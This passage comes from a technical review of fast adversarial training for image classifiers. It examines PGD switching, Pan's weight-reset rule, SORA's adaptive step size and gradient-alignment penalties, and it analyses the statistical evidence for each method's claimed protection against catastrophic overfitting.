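| FGSM with a random start, 30 epochs | 46.14% | 12 min |
| PGD switching, longer schedule | 48.43% | 28 min |
| PGD switching, then only PGD from epoch 70 | 53.09% | 41 min |
| PGD throughout | 51.74% | 166 min |

Switching to PGD made a longer schedule possible, and the longer schedule probably accounts for much of the gain over the 30-epoch run. The largest gain came from changing to PGD at epoch 70, a point fixed in advance. Li and colleagues did not compare their rule with running the same number of PGD batches at regular or random times, so we can't tell how much the check contributes.

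The check is also noisy. If each held-out batch has 128 images and true robust accuracy stays at 45%, the difference between two checks has a standard error of about six points. A drop of more than 10 points would then occur by chance in about 5% of checks, or roughly once per epoch. Each false alarm would add nearly a quarter of an epoch's computation, though a few unnecessary PGD batches are unlikely to harm the network.

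Missed collapses are a more serious problem, because the rule compares each reading only with the previous one. In the collapse that Pan timed at 75 batches, accuracy fell by an average of about 12 points every 20 batches, just above the threshold. The rule could miss a slower collapse. It would also return a network to FGSM training if the network didn't recover within 20 batches, because its accuracy would not have fallen any further.

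*SORA* suggests replacing the PGD check with PertAlign, which takes almost no computation. In the paper's collapsing run, PertAlign could have triggered the response about 50 batches before the FGSM and PGD accuracies separated. The paper reports no test of this combination, so nobody has shown that responding earlier would improve the final network.

### Resetting the weights

Pan changes the weights instead of the attack. After epoch t, his rule compares validation accuracy under PGD-10, p_t, with the best value so far. It replaces the current weights w with their running average w̄ if

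$$\max_{s \le t} p_s - p_t > 8 \text{ points},$$

provided that at least three epochs have passed since the last reset and that the run has had fewer than five resets.

The rule waits three epochs after a reset because the averaged weights usually score below the earlier best, so the condition could otherwise hold again immediately. The limit of five resets prevents the rule from resetting indefinitely when the averaged weights are losing robustness too. The rule adds no computation, because the benchmark protocol already measures validation accuracy every epoch.

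Pan used the rule with his own single-step method. A run takes 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7–0.8 hours for the strongest published fast methods and about two hours for PGD training.

The threshold of 8 points lies between the largest dip in his healthy runs (6.5 points) and the smallest dip at the start of a collapse (9.6 points). In one run, training was identical through epoch 18 with thresholds of 8 and 10. The threshold of 8 then triggered a reset at the first abnormal epoch, and the network finished with 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack. The threshold of 10 triggered a reset one epoch later, and the network finished with 7.94%.

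Pan attributes the failure to the averaged weights, which were already partly damaged. Each further epoch of delay leaves worse weights to return to. One pair of runs can't show whether the limit is usually one epoch of delay.

His other results show what happens when the threshold is too low or too high:

| Threshold, points | AutoAttack accuracy in each run | Resets in each run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50.42%, 49.90%, 50.54% | 2, 5, 3 |
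| 5 | 50.72%, 50.43%, 50.57%, 50.63% | Not given |
| 8 | 50.19%, 50.40%, 50.61%, 50.60% | 0, 0, 4, 0 |
| 10 | 7.94% | One epoch too late |
| 12 | 50.40%, 7.84% | Not given |

Pan's text gives three resets, not four, for the rescued run at a threshold of 8.

Unnecessary resets did little harm. The runs at a threshold of 3, whose resets Pan calls spurious, averaged 50.29%, compared with 50.40% for the first three runs at a threshold of 8. A missed collapse lost more than 40 points. Because a miss does so much more damage than a false alarm, the threshold should be closer to the values seen in healthy runs than to those seen in collapses. On these figures, a threshold of 5 looks safer than 8.

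### How little four runs guarantee

None of Pan's four main CIFAR-10 runs collapsed with the reset rule in place. If each run had an independent chance p of collapsing, the chance of seeing no collapse in four runs would be (1 − p)⁴. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/4} \approx 0.53$$

The result is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collapse rate of up to 53%, a limit Pan also gives. Two of his four runs without the rule collapsed. If the true collapse rate were 50% and the rule had no effect, four runs in a row would still survive about 6% of the time.

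The individual runs weaken the comparison further. The runs with seeds 1 and 2 collapsed without the rule, but with the rule, only seed 2 had any resets. Seed 1 finished at 50.40% without a reset, so the rule can't have prevented a collapse there. The two seed 1 runs must have differed for another reason, despite sharing a seed.

The reset rule could not have saved the original seed 1 run, because that run's validation accuracy under PGD-10 stayed high to the end. If a quarter of runs failed without a drop in this accuracy and the rule prevented every other collapse, all four runs would still avoid collapse about 32% of the time.

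The rule also failed in at least one other experiment, outside the four main runs. Pan describes a run that collapsed five times in 31 epochs, used up its five resets and finished at about 7.5%. Removing that limit did not restore its robustness.

The best evidence for the reset is therefore the pair of runs that were identical through epoch 18, but it comes from a single seed. Measuring the failure rate would require many more runs. If none failed, 59 runs would bring the upper limit on that rate down to 5%, which would take about 62 hours of training at 1.05 hours per run.

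On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, the rule never triggered a reset in the main runs, so the good results there come from the underlying training method and don't show whether resetting helps.

### Is the detector necessary?

Pan also reset the weights in the collapsing run at epoch 18, ignoring the validation accuracy. The network finished with 49.99% accuracy under AutoAttack, only 0.6 points below the run with the detector. The reset can work without a signal if it comes at the right time. But Pan knew from earlier training that this seed would collapse at epoch 19, which a developer starting a new run wouldn't know.

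In another control, the alarm triggered a change in the training loss instead of a reset, and the network finished at 7.05%, so detecting the collapse was not enough without a suitable response.

Together, these controls suggest that resetting the weights repairs the model and that the detector helps by timing the reset. They did not test resetting the weights every few epochs whether or not accuracy has fallen, which would require neither a detector nor advance knowledge of the collapse. This might work, since unnecessary resets did little harm, and a run without the three-epoch wait reached 50.18% despite 15 consecutive resets.

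There is also some evidence against regular resets. When Pan made his gradual pull towards the average 2.5 times stronger, the network finished at 8.15%. He argues that a strong pull undoes useful learning along with the harmful drift. Occasional full resets may not have the same effect, but only a direct comparison could settle this.

### Why the reset fails for plain FGSM

With plain FGSM training, Pan's reset rule gave 38.34% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as the benchmark's 37.28% without the rule. When he removed the limits on resets, the rule reset the weights 68 times in 100 epochs, and accuracy was 37.99%.

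According to Pan, the averaged weights drift along with the model in plain FGSM training, so each reset returns to weights that are themselves losing robustness. Training then continues with the same attack, and the problem comes back. He designed the penalties in his method partly to keep the averaged weights robust.

For plain FGSM, switching to PGD may work better than a reset because it changes the examples that cause the drift. A few PGD batches train the network on attacks that still fool it, while a reset restores older weights without changing the attack. The two studies use different schedules and tests, so this comparison supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

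### Changing the step size in every batch

*SORA* introduces PertAlign as a warning signal, but the ℓ∞ version of its training method sets the step size from the slope ratio pᵀg′/‖g‖₁ rather than from the PertAlign cosine.

For each batch, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Add uniform random noise between −ε and ε to the images, and compute the input gradient g and its sign p.
2. For each colour value of each pixel, draw a step at random between 0 and a maximum s, and move the value by that amount in the direction p.
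3. Clip the values to the valid range for an image, but not to the ε bound.
4. Run one backward pass on the attacked images to get both the weight update and the gradient g′.
5. Update a running average v of the slope ratio, giving the new value a weight of 5%, and use v to set s for later batches.

The maximum step is

$$s = \min\Big(\frac{16}{255},\ \frac{0.02}{1-v}\Big)$$

when v is below 1, and 16/255 otherwise. These are the settings for ε = 8/255. The average step is s/2, so it equals ε when s is at its limit.

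| Average slope ratio v | Maximum step s | Average step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 16/255 | 8/255 |
| 0.5 | 10.2/255 | 5.1/255 |
| 0 | 5.1/255 | 2.6/255 |
| −1 | 2.6/255 | 1.3/255 |

The formula comes from the quadratic approximation. If the loss peaks at distance A, the slope ratio for a step of size α is v = 1 − α/A, so A = α/(1 − v). *SORA* replaces the actual step α with the constant 0.02 to make training more stable.

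This replacement makes the adjustment weaker than the theory suggests. Without noise, the average step is s/2, so 1 − v = s/(2A). The formula for s then gives s² = 0.04A and an average step of 0.1√A. The step therefore shrinks more slowly than A, the distance to the peak, and overshoots when A is below 0.01, or about 2.6/255. With a constant of 0.05, the average step would overshoot whenever the peak was closer than 6.4/255.

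*SORA*'s settings search on PathMNIST, the medical image dataset, fits this calculation. With the other settings fixed, raising the constant from 0.02 to 0.05 cut accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.56% to 19.90%. A lower limit on the step size avoided that drop.

### How much of SORA's result comes from the signal?

PathMNIST is a hard dataset for single-step training. *SORA* reports the following averages over three seeds for a PreActResNet-18:

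| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.54% | 0.42% |
| GradAlign | 45.71% | 0.77% |
| N-FGSM with AAER | 81.43% | 1.89% |
| N-FGSM | 74.86% | 1.90% |
| ELLE | 79.80% | 34.60% |
| SORA | 84.88% | 35.54% |
| PGD-2 | 83.49% | 40.84% |
| PGD-10 | 77.62% | 50.70% |

N-FGSM is a version of FGSM with a larger random start and no clipping to the ε bound. AAER is Lin and colleagues' penalty on abnormal examples.

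SORA avoids the collapse that affects several other fast methods, but it beats ELLE by less than a point. PGD-2 is five points more robust than SORA and takes only about 50% more computation, with three forward and backward passes per image instead of two. SORA's result may also be somewhat inflated, because its step-size settings came from experiments on PathMNIST itself.

The ablation, which removes one part of the method at a time, is better evidence that the adaptive step matters:

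| Version of SORA | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 84.69% | 45.56% |
| Without random step sizes | 85.67% | 45.35% |
| With clamped step sizes | 86.82% | 34.08% |
| Without the adaptive step | 89.93% | 17.23% |

Removing SORA's adaptive step lowered accuracy by 28 points, but this comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from adapting the step and how much from making it shorter. A fairer control would use a constant step equal to SORA's average step.

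Results for N-FGSM suggest that a shorter step accounts for much of the gain. Halving its fixed step, without using any signal, raised accuracy under PGD-10 from 18.84% to 37.08% on PathMNIST but lowered it from 48.73% to 39.84% on CIFAR-10. The signal may therefore help mainly by setting a suitable step for each dataset, so the developer doesn't have to search for one.

On CIFAR-10, SORA used the maximum step almost all the time, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 43.83%, compared with 43.95% for N-FGSM, so this result provides little evidence about the adaptive step. N-FGSM did better with a Wide ResNet on Tiny-ImageNet, where it reached 16.58% and SORA reached 14.31%.

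### Changing the number of attack steps

A developer can use a shorter step to avoid overshooting, or use more steps. *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (Tsiligkaridis and Roberts, 2020) proposes FW-AT-ADAPT, which uses the distortion of a Frank–Wolfe attack to set the number of steps during training. Extra steps are worthwhile when distortion is low but add little when it is high.

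Tsiligkaridis and Roberts report that adjusting the number of steps according to distortion makes training more efficient without reducing robustness. The correlation they found between low distortion and catastrophic overfitting is a reason to try the method, but it doesn't show that using the signal causes the benefit. The fairest comparison would be a run with the same average number of steps, assigned independently of distortion.

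### Penalising misalignment and abnormal examples

A penalty makes the response part of the training loss. GradAlign adds λ(1 − GradAlign measure) to the usual loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This pushes the network towards aligned gradients throughout training, whether or not a collapse is near.

AAER responds more selectively. In a batch of m images with n abnormal examples, its penalty is

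$$\lambda_1 \frac{n}{m}\Big(\lambda_2 D + \lambda_3 \max(V_{\text{abnormal}} - V_{\text{normal}},\ 0)\Big)$$

D is the average fall in loss on the abnormal examples. The two V terms are the average squared changes that the attack step causes in the network's outputs on abnormal and normal examples.

Suppose D is 0.5 and the two V terms are 4 and 1. With the usual settings of 1, 1.5 and 0.15, the part in brackets is 1.2. The penalty is about 0.02 if 2 of 128 examples are abnormal, and 0.6 if 64 are. AAER therefore has little effect until abnormal examples become common, which happens during the collapse. It can still help because it acts in the same batch in which they appear.

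If there are no abnormal examples, AAER has no effect. This probably explains why N-FGSM gave the same results with and without it on TissueMNIST, a set of kidney cell images. For a PreActResNet-18, both versions had 48.15% accuracy under AutoAttack, and their clean accuracy also matched to two decimal places.

Neither penalty worked reliably on PathMNIST. *SORA* tried five values of λ for GradAlign, and the best gave 8.65% accuracy under PGD-10. Of ten settings for AAER, the best gave 32.58%, while six produced a network that appeared to predict the most common class for every image. ELLE did better, reaching 44.21%, but it needed a penalty 16 times as strong as its best setting on CIFAR-10. *SORA* proposes a competing method, though it also tested the settings that the original papers recommended.

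### When the measure becomes a target

A measure can become less informative once training optimises it, because the network can improve the measure without becoming more robust. For example, training could raise the loss at the end of the attack step just enough for an abnormal example to count as normal, while leaving a much higher loss partway along the step. The penalty would disappear, and the count of abnormal examples would wrongly suggest that the problem had gone away.

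The same could happen with GradAlign. A network could keep its gradients aligned at random nearby points while the loss remained strongly curved in the directions an attack would follow. *SORA* doesn't report the GradAlign measure for the networks that failed on PathMNIST, so its results don't show whether this happened.

Pan warns of a similar problem with penalties on the network's outputs. His penalty compares the outputs for the attacked image with those for the clean image, because a comparison with the attack's random starting point would reward the network for flattening the gradient that the attack uses. He says that using the random starting point destroyed robustness in his experiments, but his results table lists 49.85% accuracy under AutoAttack for a run that appears to use it. The warning is plausible, but this evidence for it is unclear.

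When the slope ratio falls, SORA shortens the step, which raises the ratio even if the loss is just as curved. The ratio could therefore stay stable while curvature grows. The step size would be more informative, because a steady fall would show that SORA was compensating for increasing curvature, but nobody has tested it as a warning.

A developer who trains on one measure should therefore monitor another that the training method doesn't use. An occasional test with Square Attack, which uses no gradients, would be especially useful.

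### Responses to robust overfitting

These responses are poorly suited to robust overfitting. PGD switching responds to a drop of 10 points within 20 batches, so it would not detect a decline that takes 100 epochs, like the one in Rice and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 run. Pan's rule might trigger a reset near the end of that run, when the fall reached 8 points, but by then the averaged weights could have lost robustness too.

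Li and colleagues still saw the slow decline after dealing with the sudden one. When they switched permanently to PGD at epoch 70, robust validation accuracy declined late in training, and they used early stopping to select a checkpoint from epoch 78. Training with a smaller bound of 4/255 before the switch raised the peak accuracy, but they still needed to stop early.

Some methods go beyond early stopping by responding to the loss on individual images. Yu and colleagues (2023) used stronger attacks on low-loss images, which the network already fits well, and Lin, Han and colleagues applied repeated transformations to them. Both methods slowed the decline in robustness under AutoAttack, but neither responds to a sign that the network as a whole is about to lose robustness. To test the value of such a warning, a researcher could start the same response when the warning appears in one group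 of runs and at a fixed epoch in another, then compare the final networks under AutoAttack.
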